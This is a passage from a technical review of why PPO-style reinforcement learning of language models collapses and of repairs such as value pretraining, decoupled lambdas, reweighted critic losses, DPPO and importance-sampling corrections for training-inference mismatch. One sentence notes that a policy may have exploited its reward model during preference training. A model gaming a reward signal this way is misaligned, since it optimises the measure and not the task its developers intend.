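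Yuan and colleagues prevented the length collapse by pretraining the value network. They froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the value network on the rewards those responses earned before they started updating the policy. The network's loss fell steeply at first and then slowly. They think the network first learns the right range of values and then learns which text leads to success. The slow phase seems to matter. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the AIME score was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They suspect overfitting at 150 steps, but one score per setting is weak evidence that 100 steps is best.

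By contrast, the choice of starting network made little difference in Zheng and colleagues' preference training. Starting from a reward model is probably less harmful when the task doesn't need long reasoning. When it does, a policy that stops reasoning in its first few iterations loses the behaviour that earns the reward.

### A reward that fades on the way back

The second habit, $\lambda = 0.95$, affects what the value network learns as well as the policy's advantages. With no KL penalty and no discount, the target for the prediction at token $t$ works out as

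$$\hat{G}_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{n}\lambda^{l-1}\,V_{\text{old}}(s_{t+l}) \;+\; \lambda^{n} R, \qquad n = T - t,$$

where $R$ is the final reward and $n$ is the number of steps to the last token. For a token 100 steps before the end, the reward has a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. The remaining 99.4% of the target consists of the network's own earlier predictions, and nearly two thirds of that comes from the next 20 tokens. A thousand steps before the end, the weight of the reward is about $5 \times 10^{-23}$. Early in a long response the network is therefore learning to agree with itself, and a wrong prediction can survive for a long time.

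If $\lambda$ is 1, the sum disappears and the target is $R$. But a $\lambda$ of 1 also makes the policy's advantages noisier, so Yuan and colleagues used 1 for the value network's target and a lower value for the policy. With responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, plain PPO scored 5.6% on AIME, and PPO with both repairs scored 41.9%. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the repaired version scored 48.8%.

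They also varied the policy's $\lambda$ while keeping the value network's at 1. The scores were 34.3% at 0.9, 41.3% at 0.95, 41.9% at 0.99 and 29.4% at 1. Their test without separate lambdas also scored 29.4%, and the two results matched on a second benchmark too, so that test was probably the run with both lambdas set to 1. If so, the test shows that noisy advantages hurt the policy, but it doesn't test the effect of the fading reward.

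A successor from the same company, ByteDance, fills that gap. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both repairs and added five other changes to PPO. One of these adjusts the policy's $\lambda$ to the length $l$ of the response:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}} = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,l}.$$

This gives $\lambda = 0.95$ for a response of 400 tokens and $\lambda = 0.9975$ for one of 8,000. An advantage estimate covers roughly the next $1/(1-\lambda)$ tokens, so it now covers about 5% of the response at any length. In the 8,000-token response that is 400 tokens, compared with 20 if $\lambda$ were fixed at 0.95.

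The researchers started from the Qwen2.5-32B base model and then removed each change in turn.

| Version | AIME 2024 score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 |
| Full VAPO | 60 |
| Without value pretraining | 11 |
| Without separate lambdas | 33 |
| Without the length-adjusted lambda | 45 |
| Without one of the other four changes | 46 to 55 |

Without value pretraining, the original collapse came back almost completely. Removing the separate lambdas lost 27 points, which Yue and colleagues attribute to the fading reward. The losses from removing each change sum to 123 points, but the whole package gained only 55, so they can't be read as separate contributions. The changes evidently depend on one another, and the others may need a good value network to work. Three repeated runs of the full method peaked at 60% to 61%, and none crashed.

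### Leaving out unfinished responses

PPO can still collapse after these repairs. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) set $\lambda$ to 1 for both networks, so the reward did not fade as it passed back to earlier tokens. It also trained the value network alone for 30 steps before updating the policy, which gave the value network time to correct a bad start. Many of its runs still collapsed.

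One reported cause is the common practice of leaving responses that hit the length limit out of training. Many engineers do this because such a response may get a low score even though its reasoning was sound. Leaving these responses out of only the policy's update is fairly harmless, but leaving them out of the value network's training as well changes what PPO optimises.

The derivation is short if we treat a whole response $\tau$ to one prompt as a single action. Let $C$ be the set of responses that finish in time, and let $P$ be the probability that the policy produces one of them. The mean reward among finished responses is

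$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C}\pi_\theta(\tau)R(\tau)}{P}, \qquad P = \sum_{\tau \in C}\pi_\theta(\tau).$$

The quotient rule gives its gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{\tau \in C}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau) \;-\; \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\;\frac{\nabla_\theta P}{P}.$$

A value network that sees only finished responses learns to predict exactly $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$. If we call that prediction $V_C$, write $\nabla_\theta P$ as a sum over the same responses and use the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, the two terms combine into

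$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - V_C)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau) \;\big|\; C\big].$$

The right-hand side is the policy's average update when neither network trains on unfinished responses. PPO then raises the reward of the responses that finish, but nothing in the update directly encourages finishing.

For example, suppose policy A finishes 50% of its responses, with an average reward of 0.8 on those, while policy B finishes 90%, with an average of 0.6. A scores higher on the filtered measure, which counts only finished responses. But if unfinished responses get zero reward, A averages $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.40$ over all responses and B averages $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. Training on the filtered measure can therefore move the policy from B towards A, and a better optimiser would only speed up that change.

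The value network can have this effect because a baseline leaves the average update unchanged only when the average covers everything the policy might write. Among finished responses only, the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is $\nabla_\theta \log P$, where $P$ is the probability that a response finishes. This gradient isn't zero and points in the direction that makes finishing more likely, so the baseline affects how strongly PPO pushes in that direction.

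The repair is to keep unfinished responses in the value network's training and leave them out of the policy's update only. The value network then learns the overall average, $V_{\text{all}}$, and the average update becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (V_C - V_{\text{all}})\,\nabla_\theta\log P.$$

For policy A, the added term has a weight of $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$, which pushes it strongly towards finishing. For B the weight is only 0.06, because there is less to correct. The difference can also change the sign of a single response's advantage. If policy A writes a finished response that earns 0.6, its advantage is −0.2 when the value network ignores unfinished responses and +0.2 when it counts them.

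Zhou and colleagues tested the three options on a nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model trained to write programs with graded scores. When both networks ignored unfinished responses, the reward among finished responses rose, but nearly every response eventually hit the 32,768-token limit. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's update worked best, although the reward still dropped near step 160. The derivation assumes a perfect value network and treats the response as one action, so its result may not hold exactly for each token. However, it does predict the rise in unfinished responses, which also appeared in training on mathematics. In that setting, training with only the policy's update filtered began well but later collapsed too.

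### Prompts with noisy rewards

Keeping the unfinished responses makes the value network's job harder, because the same prompt can now produce very different rewards. Zhou and colleagues looked at how this noise enters the network's updates. They wrote the prediction as $V(s) = W^{\top}h(s)$, where $h(s)$ is the network's internal summary of the text and $W$ is the final layer. For a squared-error loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(V(s) - R)^2$, the average squared size of the gradient with respect to $W$ is

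$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_W \mathcal{L}\|^2 \mid s\big] = \|h(s)\|^2\Big[\big(V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets is the error that training should remove. The second is noise in the reward, which remains even if the prediction is perfect.

If the value network's predictions for two prompts are both wrong by 0.1, the prompt with noisier rewards still produces larger gradients. For example, the rewards might have a standard deviation of 0.05 for the first prompt and 0.5 for the second. Apart from the factor $\|h(s)\|$, the typical gradient is then $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.0025} \approx 0.11$ for the first and $\sqrt{0.01 + 0.25} \approx 0.51$ for the second. The second prompt has more than four times the influence on a given update, although there is no more to learn from it. The imbalance grows as the predictions improve, because the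 squared prediction error shrinks but the reward variance does not.

EasyPPO divides each prompt's loss by the standard deviation of its rewards, estimated from the 16 or 32 responses sampled for that prompt, and rescales the resulting weights to average one. This makes the noise term the same size for every prompt. All responses to a prompt get the same weight, so the best prediction for that prompt doesn't change. A lower limit on the standard deviation prevents a prompt whose responses all earned the same reward from getting a very large weight.

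Zhou and colleagues tested the diagnosis on 512 responses from each of three points in a coding run. Prompts with more variable rewards produced larger gradients. This pattern was clearer later in training, and the reweighting removed most of it. The effect was less uniform on mathematics.

EasyPPO also limits a side effect of gradient clipping, a safeguard separate from PPO's clipping of the importance ratio. Gradient clipping shrinks an entire gradient when its length exceeds a limit, so one extreme response can shrink the contribution of every other response in its minibatch. EasyPPO splits each batch into four minibatches for the value network, so that an outlier affects only a quarter of the batch. This helps only together with the reweighting. In the coding task, unweighted training recovered from a drop with one minibatch but suffered a lasting collapse with four. With the reweighting,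 both versions stayed stable.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the full method with four others on coding (FrontierCS), maths (AIME 2024) and question answering with search (Search-R1). Each score is from a run's best checkpoint.

| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering the policy's update only | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| HL-Gauss PPO (value network as a classifier) | 10.43 | 63.13 | 42.33 |
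| VAPO, without one auxiliary loss | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's gains over PPO are modest in absolute terms, at 1.92, 1.46 and 3.74 points (14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47% in relative terms), and the main comparison has only one run per method and task. AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so the 1.46-point gain there could easily be luck. The main difference between the methods is whether they collapse during training, which best-checkpoint scores don't show. Each of the other four methods collapsed on at least one task after reaching a respectable score, while EasyPPO didn't collapse on any over 200 to 300 updates.

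A small test with different random starts for the value network supports the same conclusion. On FrontierCS, none of the three EasyPPO runs collapsed, while two of the three runs of the strongest baseline, PPO with filtering of the policy's update, did. If the two methods were equally likely to collapse and two of the six runs collapsed, both would be baseline runs one time in five by chance. The ablations make the case more convincing, because they show the same model collapsing or not depending on the weights in the value network's loss.

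VAPO had trained a 32-billion-parameter model three times without a crash, but it did badly in Zhou and colleagues' tests, which used a smaller model and other tasks. This suggests that a method shown to be stable in one setting may not be stable in others. Zhou and colleagues ran VAPO themselves and left out one of its seven changes, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to it.

### Predictions that barely change within a response

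A value network can also score well on the usual measures and still fail to tell good steps from bad ones. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VinePPO* with DeepSeekMath, a seven-billion-parameter model, on competition problems. At each step of a solution, they had the policy finish the response 256 times and took the average reward as the true value.

The predictions of PPO's value network were within 0.05 of the true value for a small share of steps early in training and for 65% at best. Its errors grew towards the end of a response, possibly because later text is more varied and less like the network's training data. When researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point, the network gave its highest prediction to the best one little more often than chance (one in five) for most of training.

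The network wasn't simply undertrained. Its explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for, was between 0.7 and 0.9, which engineers normally take as a good sign. But a network can score highly on this measure by distinguishing easy prompts from hard ones, without identifying which step in a solution made the difference. Explained variance can even rise because a run has failed. In one of Zhou's coding runs, it approached 1 only after the policy had collapsed, presumably because the rewards had become easy to predict.

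Kazemnejad and colleagues replaced the value network's predictions with the average reward of nine fresh continuations from each step, and kept the other settings they had tuned for PPO. Because of the extra sampling, each iteration took up to twice as long for the seven-billion-parameter model and up to five times as long for a 1.1-billion-parameter one. The new method still reached PPO's best accuracy on the competition problems 1.51 times as fast with the larger model and 3.0 times as fast with the smaller one. Since only the value estimates differed, poor estimates must have limited PPO's performance. The experiment tested how well PPO learns, not whether its training collapses.

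Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, found a more specific pattern that they call value flattening. In a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the measured chance of success often changed sharply from one part of a response to the next, while the value network's prediction hardly changed or sometimes moved in the wrong direction. At $\lambda = 1$, a flat prediction gives every token in the response the same advantage. PPO then trains a second network but gets little more from it than a single baseline for the whole response.

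They offer two explanations. One starts from the fact that, at $\lambda = 1$, every position in a response has the same target, $R$. If the predictions for the $T$ tokens are $v_1, \dots, v_T$ and their average is $\bar{v}$, the mean squared error over the response comes to

$$(R - \bar{v})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T).$$

The second term is the variance of the predictions within the response, so the loss penalises any variation. If a correct response has a true value of 0.2 in its first half and 0.9 in its second, predicting these values gives a loss of 0.325, while predicting 0.55 throughout gives a loss of 0.2025.

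The loss still has the correct optimum, because many other responses will pass through similar text with different outcomes. For text from which the policy succeeds with probability $q$, the average loss of predicting $v$ is $(v - q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is lowest at $v = q$. With enough data and training, the network therefore learns the true, uneven values. The penalty matters when the network trains on each text only once and can't yet distinguish one stage of a solution from another, as is usual in practice.

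The other explanation is that neighbouring positions share almost all their text, so they produce nearly the same gradient. Thousands of positions then update the network in the same direction, which makes its predictions for them more similar.

Li and colleagues therefore trained the value network at only three positions in each response, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, plus a fourth at 95% in long responses. They left the policy's update rule unchanged. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.60% to 45.57% for the four-billion-parameter model and from 48.50% to 50.51% for one with eight billion. Policy updates also became smaller and less variable. Most of the gain disappeared when the value network was trained at 16 or 64 positions.

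The explanations don't seem to fully account for why the repair works. Like fixed positions, three random positions limit the variance penalty to three predictions and are rarely neighbours. If they are drawn uniformly, the smallest gap between them averages an eighth of the response. Yet random positions gave 36.59% accuracy, slightly worse than ordinary PPO. Something about fixed positions must help, perhaps the guaranteed training near the end. Adding the position at 95% of the response raised accuracy by only about 1.5 points but cut the rate of repetitive text from 18.33% to 1.12%.

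### Predicting a category instead of a number

The form of the value network's prediction may also matter. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the network's single output with a probability for each of 101 small ranges of value. For each training example, the target spreads its probability over the ranges near the observed reward, and the network learns by classification instead of squared error. PPO then uses the average of the predicted distribution as its value estimate. The method is called HL-Gauss PPO, after the Gaussian curve that spreads the target.

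The average score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained for mathematics rose from 15.88% to 18.74% on five competition benchmarks, compared with a strong PPO baseline that already used value pretraining. The extra outputs alone don't explain the gain, because a version that put all the target's probability in one range scored 14.86%, below PPO.

*Start Classifying* links the improvement to better-calibrated predictions. With squared error, wrong responses to AIME 2024 problems had an average advantage of −0.597 and correct ones +0.227. With the classifier, the two were almost equal in size. But accurate predictions can also give unequal advantages, since a perfectly accurate prediction of 0.7 gives −0.7 for a failure and +0.3 for a success. Better evidence comes from comparing the predictions with 256 continuations from each partial response. On this test, the classifier's prediction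 error, measured by the Brier score, was 19.4% lower. The largest improvement was on partial responses that would probably fail, where the ordinary network was overconfident.

In Zhou and colleagues' runs, the classifier beat PPO on the search task but scored lower on AIME and on coding, where the policy collapsed. Better calibration on one model and task doesn't seem to guarantee stability on another.

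### What the repairs imply about the vocabulary

These repairs change the value network's starting point, its targets, its loss or the responses it learns from, but none restricts which tokens the policy may choose. If a large vocabulary were enough to make PPO collapse, the repaired runs should have collapsed too. Zhou and colleagues sampled with a top-p of 1.0, which excludes no tokens, and EasyPPO stayed stable on all three tasks. One of VAPO's other changes even lets the probabilities of unlikely tokens increase more, and removing it lowered the score from 60% to 46%.

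Li and colleagues also reproduced value flattening in FrozenLake, a simple game in which a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. The value network's predictions became flatter and less accurate as the grid grew, although the player always had the same four moves. Flattening can therefore get worse when there are more situations to evaluate, even if the number of actions stays the same.

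The vocabulary could still contribute to the instability. Unlikely tokens may cause a response to go wrong, which would make rewards noisier and the value network's task harder. None of these experiments compared vocabularies of different sizes or tested masking with and without a repaired value network. If masking does better than plain PPO, it may be making up for a badly trained value network, so it is fairer to compare masking with PPO that has these repairs.

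## Does PPO's clipping control the update when the vocabulary is large?

VAPO did worse without its looser upper clipping limit, which is surprising if clipping protects training. Clipping is meant to stop an update from moving the policy too far, but it measures the distance by the importance ratio of the single sampled token, which can be very large even when the policy has hardly changed.

### What the ratio leaves out

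If an update raises a sampled token's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001, the ratio is 100, far above the usual limit of 1.2. PPO then clips the token if its advantage is positive, even though only about 0.1% of the probability has moved. If another token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, 19% of the probability has moved, but the ratio is 0.81, just inside the lower limit of 0.8, so PPO keeps pushing the token down if its advantage is negative.

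Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use these two cases to argue that PPO limits the wrong quantity. They prefer the total variation between the policy $\mu$ that sampled the response and the current policy $\pi$:

$$D_{\text{TV}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_a \big|\mu(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big| = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[\left|\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\mu(a \mid s)} - 1\right|\right].$$

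The first form measures how much probability has moved between tokens. The second gives the same number as an average over sampled tokens, and PPO's clip uses only one of those samples at a time. In the second case above, suppose the total probability of the other tokens rises from 0.01 to 0.20, with each growing by the same factor. A sample of the common token then gives an estimate of 0.096, and a sample of any other token gives 9.5. Neither is close to the true value of 0.19, which is the average of the two estimates weighted by how often each is sampled.

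The clip lets a token move in proportion to the probability it started with:

| Probability when sampled | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.000008 | 0.000012 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 0.792 | none, since 1.188 is impossible |

If the token with a ratio of 100 has a negative advantage instead, PPO doesn't clip the ratio, so it multiplies the token's gradient by 100. By default, verl, an open-source training library, drops the gradient from such tokens once their ratio passes 3. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) kept that default when testing PPO's clip.

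A large vocabulary makes the first case common because most of its tokens must have tiny probabilities. Each one is rarely sampled, but there are tens of thousands of them, and a response can have thousands of positions where one could be sampled. The second case does not depend on vocabulary size, since a policy with only two actions could also lower one action's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 and stay inside the clipping range.

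### Limiting the probability that moves

Qi and colleagues support their choice with a bound. For responses of at most $T$ tokens and rewards no larger than $\xi$ in absolute value, they prove that

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'_\mu(\pi) - 2\,\xi\,T(T-1)\,\big(D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}\big)^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected reward, $L'_\mu(\pi)$ is the improvement estimated from the sampled responses and $D_{\text{TV}}^{\max}$ is the largest total variation at any partial response. If the total variation stays small enough, an estimated improvement is a real one. The bound is too loose to set the limit in practice, though. With 1,000 tokens, $\xi = 1$ and a total variation of only 0.01, the last term is about 200, while rewards between −1 and 1 can't differ by more than 2.

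Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO) keeps the one-sided structure of PPO's clip but changes the test for whether the policy has moved too far. The new test is $D > \delta$, where $D$ is a divergence and $\delta$ is a fixed limit.

Computing $D$ exactly would require the sampling policy's probability for every token in the vocabulary. For a Qwen3 model with 152,000 tokens, Marek and Ryabinin put the storage at 608 kilobytes per position, or 20 terabytes for 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens. DPPO's cheapest approximation treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single alternative, so the total variation becomes

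$$D^{\text{Bin}}_{\text{TV}} = \big|\mu(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\big|.$$

The binary approximation gives 0.00099 for the rare token and 0.19 for the common one. It can miss changes among the tokens that weren't sampled. If the sampled token's probability stays at 0.3 while 0.2 of probability moves from one other token to another, the approximation gives zero. A second version tracks the 20 most likely tokens, the sampled token and a single category for all other tokens, but it performed about the same as the binary one.

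Marek and Ryabinin list 0.2 as DPPO's default limit on total variation. With that limit, DPPO blocks no update that PPO with a range of 0.8 to 1.2 would allow, because PPO stops a token once its probability has moved by 0.2 times its starting value, which is never more than 0.2. Both methods allow the fall from 0.99 to 0.80, for example. Since DPPO at this setting holds likely tokens no more tightly than PPO does, any advantage has to come from giving unlikely tokens more freedom.

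Experiments with relaxed clipping support the same conclusion. Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, which keeps PPO's clip but replaces the value network with group averages. They clipped the probability ratio at 0.8 and 1.28, and most of the clipped tokens had probabilities below 0.15. When they removed the limits for tokens with a sampling probability below 0.1, the reward rose considerably faster.

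Removing only the upper limit for unlikely tokens kept the policy's choices varied but barely sped up learning. Removing only the lower limit let the probabilities of unlikely tokens with a negative advantage fall freely. Learning was much faster at first, but the reward later dropped as the policy's choices became too narrow. Removing both limits worked best, so part of the benefit came from quickly lowering the probabilities of unhelpful tokens, not only from raising those of useful ones.

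In larger runs on about 13,000 mathematics problems, Qi and colleagues compared DPPO with GRPO and with CISPO, which caps the importance weight but doesn't limit the update. Across five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, DPPO learned faster and stayed stable, while the other methods often became unstable or collapsed. DPPO also raised a learned reward faster than GRPO in two preference-training runs, but this is weaker evidence because the policy may have been exploiting its reward model.

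### Does training need the ratio at all?

The importance ratio does two jobs in PPO, which are easiest to see in the gradient for one token:

$$\nabla_\theta L_t = \mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}} \cdot \hat{A}_t \cdot \rho_t \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The factor $\rho_t$ corrects for sampling the token from a slightly older policy. The factor $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$ is 0 if PPO clips the token and 1 otherwise. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, removed one factor at a time. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and made two updates per batch.

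Training stayed stable without the correction and learned only slightly less well, but it became very unstable without clipping. The correction was also unnecessary in three other GRPO variants. This makes sense with so few updates per batch, because the ratio is 1 at the first update and usually close to 1 at the second. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2026) derives a similar conclusion, attributing stability to restraining the update rather than to the correction.

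Clipping made little difference to Dr. GRPO, one of the variants, which reached a final reward of 0.73 without it and 0.74 with it over 300 steps. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward but, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. If only one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 0.875 in Dr. GRPO and about 2.65 in GRPO. Zhang, Kim and colleagues think GRPO's larger updates make it more dependent on a limit on their size.

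PPO's clip also has no effect on the first update from a batch, whatever the clipping range, so it never limits the policy change in runs that make only one update per batch. GRPO collapsed in this setting within 800 steps. A run with a KL penalty of 0.001 collapsed around step 900, though a penalty that weak is a poor test of whether KL penalties can prevent collapse.

As a replacement, Zhang, Kim and colleagues skip any response that the current policy already finds very likely, with a geometric-mean token probability above 0.86. To change a token's probability $p$ by a small amount $d$, the policy must move by a KL divergence of at least about

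$$\frac{d^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

The same small change in probability counts about 25 times as much at $p = 0.99$ as at $p = 0.5$. The rule kept training stable with one update per batch. With four updates per batch, it matched GRPO on mathematics (average scores of 26.0% against 25.5% for one model and 34.0% against 33.0% for another). Skipping the same share of responses at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the rule must have been removing particularly harmful updates. These experiments used only models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

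### One set of weights, two sets of probabilities

Even a run with one update per batch is rarely strictly on-policy. One program, such as vLLM, generates the responses, and another, such as FSDP, computes the gradients. They load the same weights but can give the same token different probabilities, which researchers call training-inference mismatch. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found tokens that had a probability of 1 in vLLM and 0 in FSDP.

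Part of the difference comes from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result, and the two programs add in different orders. Engineers can make the mismatch much larger by running the sampler in a low-precision format such as FP8 to save time, or by letting it use weights from several updates ago. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixture-of-experts models are particularly prone to this mismatch. These models send each token through a few of many subnetworks, so a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks process it.

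The ratio that compares the current policy with the real sampler has two parts:

$$\frac{\pi_{\theta}(a)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a)} = \frac{\pi_{\theta}(a)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a)} \times \frac{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a)}{\mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the sampling program's probability and $\pi$ is the training program's. The first part measures learning since the batch began, and the second measures the mismatch between the two programs. Many systems recompute the old probabilities with the training program and clip only the first part. verl offers this as decoupled PPO, with a separate correction for the second part.

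Mismatch can cause a collapse by itself. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) established this by comparison with a system in which both programs give identical probabilities. Marek and Ryabinin explain how such small errors can grow. Imagine a task in which every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If $z_j$ is the raw score that the model gives token $j$ before converting scores to probabilities, the average update to it is proportional to

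$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\partial \log \pi(a)}{\partial z_j}\right] = \mu_j - \pi_j.$$

This is zero if the two programs agree. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.12 and the training program gives it 0.10, each update pushes the token's probability up. The sampler then receives the new weights and may again give the token a slightly higher probability than the training program does, so the push continues. The target therefore moves with the model being trained, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on another model's text has a fixed target that the model can catch up with.

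Marek and Ryabinin call this push "drift". Subtracting the group's average reward reduces it but doesn't remove it, because a partial response that is likely to succeed still has a positive average advantage. Their remedy, score centering, calculates the average push at each position and subtracts it.

### Which updates do the damage

To find the most harmful updates, Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve some of the time. A stable method should reach 100% accuracy on this test. Without a limit on the update, policy gradient collapsed even with the full importance correction, and the mismatch grew during training.

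They then blocked only updates on tokens with a negative advantage whose probability had fallen by at least 0.5 between the sampler and the current policy. These were at most 0.5% of all updates, but blocking them kept training stable. Training did not stay stable when they raised the threshold to 0.8 or measured the fall from recomputed probabilities. Qi and colleagues suggest that penalizing high-probability tokens damages the model's existing knowledge.

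Zhang, Kim and colleagues found something similar on Countdown. Training still collapsed when they skipped only the very likely responses with a positive advantage, so they had to skip those with a negative advantage as well.

A token whose probability falls by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so PPO would clip it, provided that the ratio uses the sampler's own probability. These results therefore don't show the most harmful updates escaping the clip in the way the 0.99-to-0.80 example suggests. The choice of probability in the ratio's denominator matters more here. If the sampler gives a token 0.95 and the training program recomputes it as 0.30, a ratio based on the recomputed value starts at 1, so the clip doesn't detect the mismatch. Switching DPPO to recomputed probabilities was enough to make a stable run collapse. Using the sampler's probabilities directly also avoids the recomputation,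 which Qi and colleagues put at about 25% of training compute.

### Truncated and masked importance sampling

The standard correction for mismatch is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's gradient by $\pi/\mu$. It removes drift exactly on average, but a few large ratios can dominate a batch. Truncated importance sampling caps the weight, while masked importance sampling ignores tokens with ratios outside a chosen range. Marek and Ryabinin used these settings:

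| Ratio | Exact weight | Truncated at 2 | Masked outside 0.5 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Some systems apply one weight to the whole response, the product of its token ratios. Small deviations from 1 compound across tokens, so if every token in a 1,000-token response has a ratio of 1.01, the response gets a weight of about 21,000.

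The evidence on truncation conflicts. In *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* (2025), Yao and colleagues reported that truncation stabilised training, even with heavily compressed samplers, and improved results at ordinary precision. But when Qi and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, two methods collapsed sooner with truncation than without it. Qi and colleagues suspect that truncation mostly affects unlikely tokens and so weakens what the policy learns from them, much as PPO's clip does.

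Marek and Ryabinin tested each correction separately on a simple policy gradient with one update per batch. When they added fixed noise to the sampler's weights, truncation was among the better methods. It did not collapse under the mildest noise, but it collapsed at about steps 180 and 40 under the two stronger levels. DPPO did worse, collapsing at about steps 160, 80 and 20 as the noise increased. PPO's clip worked when the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, but it failed under weight noise and low precision. This fits the clip's purpose, which is to limit changes due to learning, not numerical errors.

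With a 30-billion-parameter model and an FP8 sampler, even uncorrected policy gradient was stable over 800 steps. Under the harshest compression, score centering reached 30% training accuracy, truncation reached 12%, and every other method stayed below 5%. The researchers deliberately made the mismatch severe so that differences would appear in short runs, and they didn't tune the rival methods. DPPO's poor result therefore doesn't contradict its success in Qi and colleagues' tests, where the mismatch was milder.

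These groups may disagree about truncation because their large ratios have different causes. With one update per batch and fresh weights, a large ratio is purely numerical error, so capping it loses little. Over several updates, a large ratio can also reflect something the policy has just learned. None of the groups tested this explanation directly.

Truncation can also be helpful without being sufficient. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on responses from a policy up to ten updates old. Capping whole-response weights at 8 delayed collapse longer than any other cap or mask they tried, but the run still collapsed. Beforehand, a few responses had come to dominate each batch. They measure this with the effective sample size,

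$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of response $i$. If seven responses have a weight of 1 and an eighth has a weight of 20, the batch is worth about 1.8 responses. Capping the large weight at 8 raises that only to about 3.2. Their own method also lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls.

Masking results depend on the task and on how much text the mask removes. *CARM* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5 models with GRPO and compared several masks over three random seeds. Compared with no extra mask, masking single tokens lowered the nine-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score from 64.13% to 57.90% but raised its average code score from 58.44% to 65.43%. Masking whole responses by their average log-ratio gave 67.29% on mathematics. That average can hide large errors because ratios of 10 and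 0.1 cancel out. Averaging the absolute log-ratios instead gave 70.42%.

A fixed correction may also be wrong for part of a run. *AIS* (2026) reports that the mismatch from FP8 sampling helps exploration early in training but harms training as the policy becomes more certain. Its method adjusts the correction's strength for each batch. On most tasks it matched training with a 16-bit sampler and generated responses 1.5 to 2.76 times as fast.

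### Reducing the mismatch at its source

Another option is to make the two programs agree more closely. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) recommends replacing bfloat16 with FP16, which also uses 16 bits but keeps more digits. For log-probabilities between −8 and −16, bfloat16 rounding can shift the ratio by about 6%. Neighbouring FP16 numbers in that range are 1/128 apart, so the shift is less than 1%.

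FP16 covers a smaller range of magnitudes, so very small gradients would round to zero. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large number before computing gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same number before updating the weights. The software lowers the multiplier when a gradient overflows and raises it after a stretch without overflows. Common training libraries include loss scaling, so switching to FP16 takes a configuration change or a few lines of code.

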